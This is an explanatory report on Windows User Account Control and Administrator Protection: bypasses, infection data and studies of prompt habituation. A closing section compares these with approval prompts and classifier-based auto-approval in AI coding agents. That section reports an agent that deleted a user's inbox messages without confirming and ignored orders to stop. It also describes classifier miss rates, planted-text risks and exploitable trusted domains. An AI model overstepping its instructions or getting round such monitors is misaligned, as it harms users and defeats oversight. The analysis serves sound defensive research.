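Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Updates as Part of Secure Future Initiative* (2024) reported in November 2024 that Administrator Protection was available in preview. Microsoft first released it to the public in an optional update, which Microsoft's *December 9, 2025—KB5072033 (OS Builds 26200.7462 and 26100.7462)* (2025) dates to 28 October 2025. By 1 December, Microsoft had disabled it because of an application compatibility problem. Forshaw thought this was probably unrelated to the bypasses.

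Testing continued in 2026. Windows Report's *KB5079492 (Dev) & KB5079491 (Beta) Bring Administrator Protection Toggle* described test versions of Windows that let users turn on Administrator Protection in Settings. Previously, it had been available only on computers managed by an IT department.

Another flaw came to light before the second release. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute on 9 June, describes a flaw that let someone with access to a computer bypass Administrator Protection. It rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10 and lists the Windows builds that fix it. Microsoft had disabled the feature six months earlier, so the flaw probably put few people at risk outside the test programme.

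Administrator Protection began to return on 27 August 2026, off by default, according to Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026). It works on the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11, but not yet on Windows Server or Microsoft's cloud-hosted desktops. Microsoft tells people to turn it on through Intune or Group Policy, mainly tools for company administrators, although its documentation also lists a preview switch in the Windows Security settings.

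In January 2025 spoofy wrote that the feature would eventually become the default. Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (29 September 2026) still describes it as off by default, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced any change by early December 2026.

### From "security boundary" to "not classified"

Microsoft's description of Administrator Protection changed between the feature's announcement and its second release. In January 2025, spoofy gave the main aim of Administrator Protection as "a strong security boundary" between ordinary and elevated programs. That May, Microsoft told developers that the feature introduced a "new security boundary". But the August 2026 release note says Administrator Protection "is not classified as a formal security boundary" and that it makes attacks harder by separating the user's profile from the administrator's.

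The servicing criteria agree with the later description. The version that Microsoft revised on 20 May 2026 lists ten boundaries, and Administrator Protection isn't among them. By default, an unlisted component isn't a boundary. The omission alone would prove little, because Microsoft made that revision while the feature was withdrawn, but the August note confirms that Administrator Protection isn't a boundary.

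Despite the change, Microsoft may still fix bypasses of Administrator Protection, which it often didn't do for UAC. The criteria also list security features that aren't boundaries but that Microsoft still commits to fixing, such as BitLocker disk encryption. Administrator Protection is on neither that list nor the list of defence-in-depth features, which includes UAC. A researcher might also argue that breaking into the hidden account crosses the boundary between two users, which Microsoft does defend.

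In practice, Microsoft fixed all of Forshaw's findings and gave the June flaw a public vulnerability entry and a fix, which is better treatment than UAC bypasses usually received. But the June fix came before the August note, and Microsoft hasn't publicly committed to keep handling such flaws this way.

### Forshaw's verdict and the case for narrower grants

Forshaw thought Administrator Protection improved on ordinary UAC, "assuming it becomes enabled by default". Malware would probably still get administrator rights by pestering or deceiving people into approving a prompt, but Forshaw expected Microsoft to fix any silent bypasses. The feature is still off by default, and those fixes are not assured now that Microsoft has stopped calling it a security boundary.

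Forshaw's main criticism in the Google Project Zero review was that Microsoft had adjusted UAC instead of replacing it, and so had carried over almost twenty years of unfixed bypasses. Forshaw would also have preferred a separate mode that administrators could assign to specific people, because Administrator Protection replaces the older kind of elevation for every administrator on the computer.

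Forshaw also wanted a way to grant specific rights for specific tasks, and suggested "a proper version of sudo" or something like Linux capabilities, which divide root's power into separate rights. A program that only needs to set the clock can then receive that right and no others. Spoofy had listed more granular use of administrator rights among Administrator Protection's principles, but an approved program still gets an administrator token, so the user has to trust the photo editor's installer with the whole machine even though it only needs to write to one folder.

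Microsoft added a sudo command to Windows in 2024, but it has no equivalent of the sudoers file, so a company can't use it to let Alice restart a web server and do nothing else. When someone types sudo before a command in an ordinary command window, Windows shows a UAC prompt and, if the user approves, runs the command with administrator rights. This saves opening a separate elevated window.

Forshaw suspected that compatibility was the real obstacle, because Microsoft hadn't designed Windows for such a radical change. Forshaw still thought the safest choice was never to run as an administrator with any version of UAC.

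## What the prompts achieved against malware and user error

Forshaw expected malware to go on getting administrator rights by pestering or deceiving people, even if Microsoft closed every silent bypass. How much the prompts helped therefore depends on how people answered them and on how much malware could do without asking. UAC could have reduced harm in four ways:

- People might refuse a malicious program before it was installed.
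- Malware that was already running might do less damage because it lacked administrator rights.
- Users might avoid some of their own mistakes.
- Developers might rewrite their programs to work without administrator rights.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, malware that runs with standard user rights never triggers a prompt, so whether people read prompts doesn't affect how much damage it can do. DeVaan made a similar distinction in 2009, between malware getting onto a computer and what it could do once there.

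### Infection rates by Windows version

Microsoft distributes a free Malicious Software Removal Tool through its update services. It checks computers for a list of common or serious malware and removes what it finds. Microsoft's infection rate is the number of computers cleaned for every 1,000 that ran the tool.

Vista did better than XP by this measure. According to Microsoft's *Security Intelligence Report 7*, the infection rate of Vista Service Pack 1 was 61.9 percent lower than that of XP Service Pack 3. The table gives later figures, the 2010 row from gHacks' *Microsoft Report Confirms Lower Infection Rate On Windows 7* and the rest from Microsoft's two reports on 2013:

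| Period | Windows XP | Windows Vista | Windows 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (32-bit editions) | 15.9 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| April–June 2013 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| July–September 2013 | 9.5 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| October–December 2013 | 24.2 | 32.4 | 25.9 |

In the second quarter of 2013, Vista computers encountered malware about as often as XP computers, but their infection rate was 40 percent lower. Microsoft's encounter rate was 16.5 percent for Vista and 16.3 percent for XP. This rate is the share of computers running Microsoft's real-time security software that came across malware, including malware the software blocked.

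UAC may have contributed to that gap, but Vista also introduced or improved several other defences. Microsoft's *How Windows Vista Helps Protect Computers From Malware* lists UAC alongside Internet Explorer's Protected Mode, Windows Defender, restrictions on Windows' background services, and a control panel for security settings. Newer versions of Windows also lacked some of the flaws that older malware exploited. For example, the Conficker worm relied on a vulnerability that Windows 8 never had.

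Later versions of Windows give a rough check on how much UAC mattered. Windows 7 weakened the default setting by elevating many Windows components silently, so if the prompts had been the main reason for Vista's lower infection rate, Windows 7 should have done worse. In 2010 its rate was about half of Vista's. By the first half of 2012, Vista had the lowest rate of any Windows version and Windows 7 came close behind, according to Dark Reading's *Windows 7 Malware Infection Rates Soar*, although the design of UAC hadn't changed in either. Windows 8 kept Windows 7's default setting, and its infection rate in the second quarter of 2013 was 1.6 per 1,000, a third of Windows 7's.

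The people using each version also differed. In 2010, the 64-bit edition of Windows 7 had 2.5 infections per 1,000 computers, compared with 3.8 for the 32-bit edition. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 7 Infection Rate Lower Than Windows XP* quotes Microsoft's suggestion that 64-bit Windows appealed to a "more technically savvy audience". Early buyers of any new version may also be more careful than average, which would make its infection rate rise as other people adopt it.

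In the third quarter of 2013, computers that never had real-time protection running were 6.7 times as likely to be infected as those that always did, according to Microsoft, while XP's infection rate was 1.8 times Vista's. A modest difference in how many people on each version ran up-to-date security software could therefore account for a good part of the gap between XP and Vista.

The last row of the table has a different explanation. In December 2013 Microsoft added Rotbrow, a program that claimed to protect browsers from unwanted add-ons, to the removal tool's list. Microsoft had known about Rotbrow since 2011 but hadn't seen it do anything malicious until researchers found that some versions secretly installed Sefnit, malware that makes money from fake clicks on advertisements. The tool then removed Rotbrow from computers where it might have been for years, and the worldwide infection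 rate tripled in one quarter.

Cluley pointed out in *Your Windows 7 PC is more likely to have malware* that this put Windows 7 above XP. Vista was higher still. Microsoft said the spike didn't measure the security of the operating systems. That is right, but the same objection applies to quarters when newer versions had lower rates, because the rate always depends partly on what Microsoft has decided to look for. By the last quarter of 2014, Vista's rate was back down to 5.2, according to Microsoft's *Latest data shows newer versions of Windows have lower malware infection rates*.

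### Computers with UAC turned off

Comparing computers with UAC on to computers with it off, within one version of Windows, would avoid many of these problems. Microsoft published something close to this in 2011. Computerworld's *Users turning off UAC put their PCs at risk, says Microsoft* reports that, on one day, UAC was off on nearly 23 percent of the computers where Microsoft found certain dangerous worms and rootkits (malware that hides deep in the system).

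The figure means little without the share of all computers that had UAC off. Cross had said in 2008 that 88 percent of Vista users kept it on. If 12 percent of all computers still had it off in 2011, those computers would have been infected about 2.2 times as often as the rest:

*(23 ÷ 12) ÷ (77 ÷ 88) ≈ 2.2*

But Joe Faulhaber, the Microsoft engineer who published the 23 percent figure, also listed malware that turned UAC off after getting in, including variants of the Sality virus, the Alureon rootkit and a family of fake antivirus programs. So on some of the infected computers, UAC was off because of the infection. Faulhaber didn't say how many, so it's unclear from the data whether turning UAC off made infection more likely.

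### A prompt assigned at random

*It's All About The Benjamins* (Christin, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) is the best test of whether a UAC prompt stops people from running an unknown program, though its main question was how little an attacker would have to pay people to run a program that might be malware.

In September 2010 the researchers posted a job on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Workers had to download a program, run it for an hour and type in the code it displayed. The researchers didn't explain what the program did. It ran a timer and reported some details about the computer, including which other programs were running. The researchers raised the payment each week for five weeks and didn't let anyone who had been paid take part again.

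| Payment | Viewed the task | Downloaded the program | Ran it | Ran it, as a share of viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 141 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 135 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 190 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 510 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 738 | 474 | 43% |

Each download had a 50 percent chance of asking for administrator rights, which caused a UAC prompt on Vista and Windows 7. Christin and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people ran the two versions. The effect was so slight that they left the prompt out of the rest of their analysis.

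Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the infection rates, because the two groups should have had similar computers, habits and security software. The result probably understates the effect of the prompt, because the XP users who took part never saw one, whichever version they downloaded, and some Vista and Windows 7 users may have turned UAC off. The researchers argued that including these users reflected how people really used UAC. That is reasonable for estimating UAC's effect on everyone, but less so for estimating the effect of seeing a prompt.

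In *Paying People to Infect their Computers*, Schneier was also cautious about the result, because nobody knows much about who Mechanical Turk workers are. Some may have used a computer they didn't mind infecting. At least 17 of the 965 people who ran the program did so in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits what a program can do to the real one.

More importantly, everyone who saw the prompt had just decided to run the program and expected to be paid for it. They read that the program needed permission to make changes, but nothing in the prompt gave them a new reason to distrust it. People might be more likely to refuse a prompt that appeared while they were reading email. The experiment is good evidence that UAC does little to dissuade people who want a program, as they usually do when malware poses as something useful. Johansson had predicted this, citing an old joke among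 security specialists that people will choose dancing pigs over security.

### Malware without administrator rights

UAC's effect on malware that was already running is easier to establish, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Windows blocks processes with standard user rights from changing protected files. Russinovich expected most 2009 malware to malfunction under UAC because its writers, like other developers, had assumed that users would be administrators.

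Malware authors soon stopped assuming they would have administrator rights. ITPro Today quotes a 2011 account by Faulhaber, who said the "nearly universal" advice on their forums was to put malware in the user's own profile and run it with the user's rights, instead of installing it for the whole computer. Faulhaber admitted that this was "unfortunately not a big problem for malware". Microsoft had been asking legitimate developers to do the same since Vista.

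*UAC Impact on Malware* (2013), a guide for people who investigate infected computers, explains that unless malware can gain administrator rights, it can change only the places that the user can change, usually the user's profile and any mapped drives. A mapped drive is a folder on another computer, such as a company's file server, that appears on the user's computer as a local disk.

This helps investigators because they have fewer places to search. The malware also can't switch off protected security software or read other users' files on the computer. But an office worker's profile and mapped drives may hold nearly all the data that matters to the worker, and perhaps to a whole department.

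BeyondTrust's *Why Less Is More With Admin Rights* gives a more favourable estimate. The company reviewed 256 vulnerabilities that Microsoft described in 2010 and concluded that removing administrator rights would better protect companies from 75 percent of the critical ones in Windows 7. BeyondTrust had a commercial interest in a high number. The figure also applies to users without administrator rights, not to administrators who can regain them by clicking yes, and it counts vulnerabilities rather than attacks.

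No one seems to have a good measurement of how much damage UAC prevented on real computers. In their 2017 paper *Malware Privilege Level vs. Infection Strength on Windows 7*, Thompson and Buedel still treated it as an open question whether people who used an administrator account for everything were more vulnerable to malware.

### How malware still got elevated

Some malware did need administrator rights, for example to hide from security software. Besides using the silent bypasses, it could get these rights in two ways that relied on the user.

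Malware could arrive with software the user wanted. Suppose a user downloads a photo editor's installer from a website that packages free software with extra programs. The user expects a UAC prompt and approves it. The extra programs then inherit the installer's administrator rights. The user may have read the prompt carefully and been right to approve the photo editor.

Malware spread widely in this way in 2013. One family, Brantall, acted as an installer for legitimate programs, but it added others people hadn't asked for and sometimes set itself up as a Windows service, which requires administrator rights. Researchers saw both Brantall and Rotbrow install Sefnit. In the last quarter of 2013, 3.55 percent of the computers that reported to Microsoft had encountered Brantall and 5.9 percent had encountered Rotbrow. These figures include attempts that security software blocked, and Microsoft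 didn't say how many of the successful installations involved a UAC prompt.

More information at the time of installation might have helped some of these users. Christin and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study by Good and others, in which most participants chose to install file-sharing and desktop programs that came with spyware. Most of those who regretted it did so only after the researchers showed them a much more explicit description of what they had agreed to. A UAC prompt contains far less information, giving the program's name and, if the program is signed, its publisher, but not what the program will do.

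The other way was for malware to keep requesting approval. If the user clicks Cancel, Windows refuses only that request, and the malware can make another immediately. On the secure desktop the user can't do anything else until they answer, so a program that makes continuous requests can make the computer unusable.

If a user refuses a malicious request nine times out of ten, and each decision is independent, the chance of refusing ten requests in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Malware that triggers the prompt ten times would then have about a 65 percent chance of being approved at least once. Real decisions aren't independent, because some people would grow suspicious and look for the cause, while others would give in to make the dialog go away. There don't seem to be any published figures on how often malware used repeated prompts or how often they worked.

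UAC has this weakness because a single approval gives a program enough power to make sure it never needs approval again, while a refusal applies only to the current request.

### What an approval rate can show

Microsoft's most direct figures on how people answered prompts were approval rates. Home administrators approved 91 percent of prompts, and Fathi suspected they did so out of habit. Cross took the 7 percent of prompts that users cancelled as a sign that they were paying attention. Neither conclusion follows from the figures, because almost all the prompts were probably harmless.

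Imagine 1,000 prompts, of which 10 come from harmful programs, and four people who answer all of them:

| How the person answers | Harmless requests approved, out of 990 | Harmful requests approved, out of 10 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 990 | 0 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 990 | 10 | 100% |
| Refuses 9% at random | about 901 | about 9 | 91% |
| Refuses all the harmful requests and 80 harmless ones | 910 | 0 | 91% |

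The approval rates of the perfect judge and the person who never reads a prompt differ by one percentage point. The last two people approve prompts at the same rate as Fathi's home administrators, but one stops every harmful program and the other stops about one in ten.

With 1 percent of requests harmful, the calculation is:

*approval rate = 0.99 × share of harmless requests approved + 0.01 × share of harmful requests approved*

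If 1 percent of prompts are harmful, approvals of those prompts can add at most one percentage point to the overall approval rate. Only that part of the rate matters for security, and ordinary variation in how people answer harmless prompts will hide it. The 1 percent is an assumption, since Microsoft didn't publish the real share. If harmful prompts were rarer, their effect on the approval rate would be even harder to detect.

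A higher approval rate can reflect an improvement in the prompts. If Microsoft removed confusing prompts that people used to cancel by mistake, the rate would rise without anyone becoming less careful. To judge how well the prompts work, someone has to know which requests were harmful and count the answers to those separately. Microsoft couldn't easily do that with reports from customers' computers, but researchers can do it in an experiment by creating the suspicious requests themselves.

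### How people used UAC

Motiee's *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation* studied how people used standard user accounts and elevation prompts. Motiee, Kirstie Hawkey and Konstantin Beznosov reported the main results in 2010, from a user study and interviews with 45 people. All 45 used an administrator account. The researchers judged that 69 percent of them, or about 31 people, didn't use UAC correctly. Ninety-one percent didn't know the benefits of a standard account or the risks of an administrator account. They knew only that standard accounts stopped them from doing things.

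Forty-five people are too few to give a precise figure for all Windows users, but three years after Vista's release, not one of them had switched to a standard account, which Microsoft had hoped UAC would encourage. If most people don't know what administrator rights are for, they can't assess whether to grant them when prompted.

Credential prompts could also be imitated to steal passwords. In *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had 504 Mechanical Turk workers evaluate online games. One site appeared to need extra software and showed an imitation of the password window of the participant's own operating system. In the most effective versions, over 20 percent of participants typed in a password that they later said was real, even though the imitation window was only part of a web page.

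### Habituation and dialogs that force attention

Schneier and other critics of Vista predicted that people would stop reading a dialog they saw too often. Researchers have since measured this decline in attention, which they call habituation, though mostly with warnings other than UAC's.

BYU Marriott's *Paying Attention to Notifications* describes how Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and their colleagues at Brigham Young University, who had earlier studied habituation at single points in time, tracked it over days and weeks. In a five-day laboratory experiment, they recorded participants' brain activity and eye movements as warnings appeared. In a three-week field study, other participants chose, installed and evaluated three phone apps a day for 15 days. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested, some of them alarming, such as "Record microphone audio any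 time".

Attention to the warnings declined over the five days and partly recovered overnight. In the field study, people became less likely to heed the warnings as the weeks passed. Varying the look of the warning made both declines smaller. The field result matters more for UAC because participants were deciding about an app, not just looking at pictures of warnings. But three apps a day is more than most people install, and most UAC prompts contain nothing as alarming as a request to record the microphone.

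Varying the look of UAC's prompt each time would also make fakes harder to spot, because a user who expects the dialog to change has no reason to suspect one that looks slightly wrong.

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested what they called attractors, changes to a dialog meant to make people look at the important part before they could approve it. They ran three experiments with Mechanical Turk workers, the first two of which also used the story about evaluating games. Participants had to be in the United States, be at least 18 and use Windows Vista or 7, and each saw only one dialog.

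In the first experiment, a game seemed to need Microsoft's Silverlight plugin, and a copy of a Windows installation dialog appeared. For some participants the publisher was "Microsoft Corporation". For others it was "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with two i's and with zeros in place of o's. Several of the attractors came into play when the mouse reached the button for installing:

- One hid the publisher's name and revealed it over four seconds, with the button disabled until it had finished.
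- One made users drag the mouse across the name.
- One made them type the name, with copying and pasting disabled.
- One simply opened a small second window that asked them to look at the name.

Users could refuse at any time. For comparison, the researchers tested yellow text on a black background, which follows American standards for warning signs and doesn't delay users.

The second experiment showed participants a request for permission either to store a cookie or to access all the files and folders on the computer. The researchers' preferred attractors reduced the share of people who chose the riskier option by up to half. The effect was statistically significant in the first experiment and similar in size in the second, which had fewer participants.

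A new design may work at first because it is unfamiliar, so the third experiment showed participants the same dialog many times with nothing useful in the highlighted field. It then put information there that they needed to answer correctly. Participants whose dialogs had the preferred attractors were two to three times as likely to notice the information the first time it appeared as those who saw an ordinary dialog. Participants knew that the dialogs were part of the experiment, so they had nothing at stake except the task.

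Every group in the third experiment saw many repetitions before the change, so the experiment could show which design worked best on people who had stopped paying attention, but not how much the repetition had reduced their attention. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues returned to the experiment in *Harder to Ignore* to examine that effect.

These results are encouraging for prompts that appear rarely and contain a clear sign of danger, but UAC prompts often contained no such sign. Anyone can recognise a misspelled publisher once they look at it. In the attack that Russinovich described, however, malware replaces an unsigned Setup.exe and the prompt contains no clue to notice, so looking at the file name for four seconds wouldn't help.

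Warnings can also make people more cautious without helping them judge risk. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues mention an earlier project in which they redesigned several warnings. Users responded better to the new versions but were no better at telling high risks from low ones. In the approval-rate example, this would mean refusing more requests of every kind. Each attractor also slows down every harmless request. The researchers expected the typing requirement to be "quite annoying" and thought it might suit decisions where a mistake would be particularly serious.

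### Users' own mistakes

There is very little evidence on whether UAC or sudo prevented mistakes, even though sudo's developers wrote it partly because administrators forgot that they were root. There seems to be no controlled study comparing the errors people make with sudo to those they make in a root session, and no before-and-after count from an organisation that switched.

The mistakes that the prompts prevented are hard to count. Sudo's log contains the commands that people ran and the ones it refused, but not those that people decided against at the password prompt. On Windows, some of the 7 percent of prompts that users cancelled must have followed a double-click on the wrong file, while others came from people who wanted the program but didn't understand the dialog. Microsoft's published figures don't separate the two groups.

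Without data, one can only ask which mistakes each system could catch. Running with standard user rights gives strong protection, without needing a prompt, against commands that a person never meant to run as administrator, such as one with a typo that would delete a system folder.

File permissions stop protecting Alice from her own mistakes when she puts "sudo" in front of a command. Suppose she wants to delete the folder /var/log/old but types a space before "/old". The command will now delete all of /var/log, where the system keeps its logs. Sudo may ask for her password, and once she types it correctly, the logs are deleted. The password prompt gives her a chance to reread the line, but it doesn't draw her attention to the space, and it doesn't appear at all if she used sudo two minutes earlier.

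Having to type "sudo" each time probably helps more. It reminds the user that this particular command will run as root, even when the cache lets her skip the password. She would get no such reminder in a root session. But people can type "sudo" out of habit too, especially after Unix has just refused a command without it.

A UAC prompt is somewhat better at catching a slip, because it appears when a program asks for rights that the user may not have expected it to need. Someone who meant to open a document and gets a request from an installer has a good reason to click no. The prompt can't catch anything that happens inside the program after approval. If an administrator approves a disk-partitioning tool and then picks the wrong disk, UAC won't warn them again.

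### How software changed

The evidence that UAC changed how developers write software is the best of the four, although most of it comes from Microsoft. By 2008, fewer programs that were not part of Windows were among the main sources of prompts, and in 2009 Russinovich cited Fathi's figures as a sign that UAC was influencing developers. Some of the fall may be due to Microsoft's logo programme, or to companies that had moved their staff to standard accounts for other reasons. There is no comparison group because UAC affected every developer of Windows software at the same time.

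Malware authors also rewrote their programs to run with standard user rights, and Faulhaber attributes this to UAC. They had no interest in Microsoft's logo or in good practice, so their response makes it more plausible that UAC led other developers to change their code too.

Change was slow in places, including at Microsoft. Visual Studio 2005, the company's tool for writing software, displayed a startup message advising users to run it as administrator, even after a service pack. Johansson pointed out that only developers doing certain tasks needed to. Microsoft was giving this advice to the same developers it wanted to write programs for standard users.

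Habituation weakened this effect much less than the others. Customers who clicked yes without reading still lost a few seconds each time and could still blame the program's developer for the delay. Once the developer fixed the program, it ran with fewer rights on every customer's computer, including those of people who would have approved anything.

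## Approval prompts in AI agents compared with User Account Control

Users approve a UAC prompt to give a program administrator rights. When they approve a coding agent's prompt, they let the agent run one command or edit one file, which it can usually do without administrator rights. Much of UAC's history is still relevant because both systems rely on a busy person to judge a request they didn't write.

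### One command, from proposal to execution

Suppose Alice asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a web project on her own computer. In Manual mode, a command goes through these steps, according to Anthropic:

1. The language model proposes an action, for example the command "npm test", with the description "Run the test suite".

2. Claude Code, the conventional software around the model, compares the command with Alice's rules. It applies rules that forbid a command first, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow it without one. If she has forbidden every command that begins with "aws", a narrower rule can't make an exception.

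3. If no rule applies, Claude Code checks whether it recognises the command as read-only, such as one that lists the files in a folder. It runs most of those without a prompt.

4. Otherwise, it displays the description and the command and asks Alice whether to proceed. She can approve this command, approve similar commands from then on, or refuse.

5. If she approves, the command runs with her own rights. Unless she has also set up a sandbox, which restricts what the command can reach, it can change or delete any file that she can.

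The rules in step 2 are more reliable than an instruction to the model, because Claude Code applies them regardless of the model's output. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told a different agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox without confirming and didn't stop when told to.

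Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, runs in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default Codex can edit files and run commands in the project's folder without asking, but has no network access. It requests approval to go beyond those limits, much as a program with standard user rights requests elevation.

| | UAC on Vista | Claude Code in Manual mode | Codex by default |
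|---|---|---|---|
| What causes a prompt | A program needs administrator rights | Most commands and file edits | An action needs the network or changes files outside the project |
| What one approval covers | Everything the program does until it exits | One command or edit | One action outside the sandbox |

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing Manual mode as Claude Code's default with auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic has since extended this default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

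### Whether people still read the prompts

Users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in early 2026. In August, Anthropic reported a figure of 97 percent. As with UAC, the approval rate doesn't show how many harmful requests users approved, because nearly all the requests may have been harmless.

The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code asked them to approve before it started work. They do sometimes disagree with the agent, then, but a person can reject a plan simply because it's a poor way to fix a bug.

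Anthropic also tested how people respond to a request known to be harmful, a kind of test that Microsoft never published for UAC. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

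Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after they had answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, though Anthropic didn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

Repetition within the session can't be the main problem, because about 83 percent of people approved the dangerous command even near the start. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from other work, or not understood the command. They also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers might do better on their own projects. The result is still the strongest direct evidence that people approve dangerous requests from agents, though it comes from a company that used it to justify a change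 to its product.

Developers' own accounts are more mixed. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. But 76.6 percent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely than other requests. If that's accurate, attention doesn't decline equally for every kind of request. However, people tend to overestimate how careful they are, and the survey didn't record what they clicked.

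Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that people couldn't start a large task and leave it running under Claude Code's old default. By the August figures, 62 percent of users had at some point either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

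*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. It compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because the reviewer tires.

Yan's experiment provides the best evidence against simply cutting the number of prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second group had a model review the actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

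The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than the group that judged every action. Yan reports 140 rules, four per person, so the rules group had 35 members, who faced 245 unwanted actions in total. They let 148 through and so blocked about 40 percent. The group that judged every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more, or about 60 percent.

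Fewer prompts didn't make the people in this group more discerning. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 unwanted actions ran because someone approved them when asked, not because of careless rules.

Sixty percent is far better than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's test, but Yan's conditions were also much easier. Participants answered at most 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. A developer may answer hundreds of prompts in a day without meeting a harmful one. Yan's experiment shows that people can catch an agent overstepping when it happens often, which is consistent with the lesson from UAC that people stop checking prompts when problems are rare.

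### Agents that need less permission

UAC's most lasting success was that developers rewrote programs to work without administrator rights. Codex's sandbox similarly lets the agent do most of its work without asking for approval.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user if Codex had required manual approval. The proportions depend on the work and the sandbox's settings, but it would be hard to reduce interruptions that much by rewording prompts.

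A limit can also remove rights once a job no longer needs them. When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, it can use passwords and keys while it sets up a project, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work. The agent then can't send them elsewhere, so nobody has to notice and refuse a request to do so.

UAC is a weaker precedent for who makes the changes that reduce prompts. A badly written Windows program caused the same prompt every day, and its developer could fix the program. An agent writes new commands for each task, and many of them, such as those that download a software library, really need network access. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because users have to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do.

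Users may therefore reduce the number of prompts themselves, in unsafe ways. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Python can run almost any program, so this rule removes most of the protection. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals.

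Popular coding agents have far fewer makers than Windows software did. One company can therefore remove most prompts for many users at once, as Anthropic did by making auto mode the default. OpenAI added a similar automated check to Codex in April 2026, but users have to turn it on.

### Automated approval and auto-elevation

In Windows 7, Microsoft reduced prompts by silently elevating selected Windows components, and Davidson then showed how other programs could use those components' elevated rights. Claude Code's auto mode also removes most prompts. It approves some kinds of action without review, mainly reading files and editing files inside the project, where the user can check the changes afterwards. It sends most shell commands and web requests to the second model, a classifier that decides whether to block them.

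The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also leaves out the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted text in them.

In the version that Anthropic described in early 2026, the classifier first gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it decided to block an action, it considered the action again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic published the error rates for the first stage alone and for the two together:

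| Test | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by mistake: 10,000 ordinary actions by staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed: 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms to about a twentieth but let more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

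Auto-elevation had a different weakness, because it elevated trusted programs without checking what they were doing. Auto mode's classifier checks each action, so an attacker who takes control of the agent still has to get a harmful command past it. This is the best reason to expect auto mode to resist attacks better than auto-elevation did.

Some parts of auto mode still work like a list of trusted programs, and Anthropic has had to restrict them much as Microsoft restricted auto-elevation. Microsoft refused to auto-elevate command shells because they run whatever they're given. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any rule that lets the agent run every Python command or every shell command, because those commands would otherwise skip the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will never be complete.

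Organisations can also set which code repositories, storage and internet domains the classifier trusts, according to Anthropic. By default, it trusts the project's folder and the remote repositories already connected to that folder when the session starts. It doesn't trust repositories connected later, so the agent can't add an outside destination and then treat it as safe. But if an organisation trusts a whole domain where outsiders can also store files, an attacker could use that exemption.

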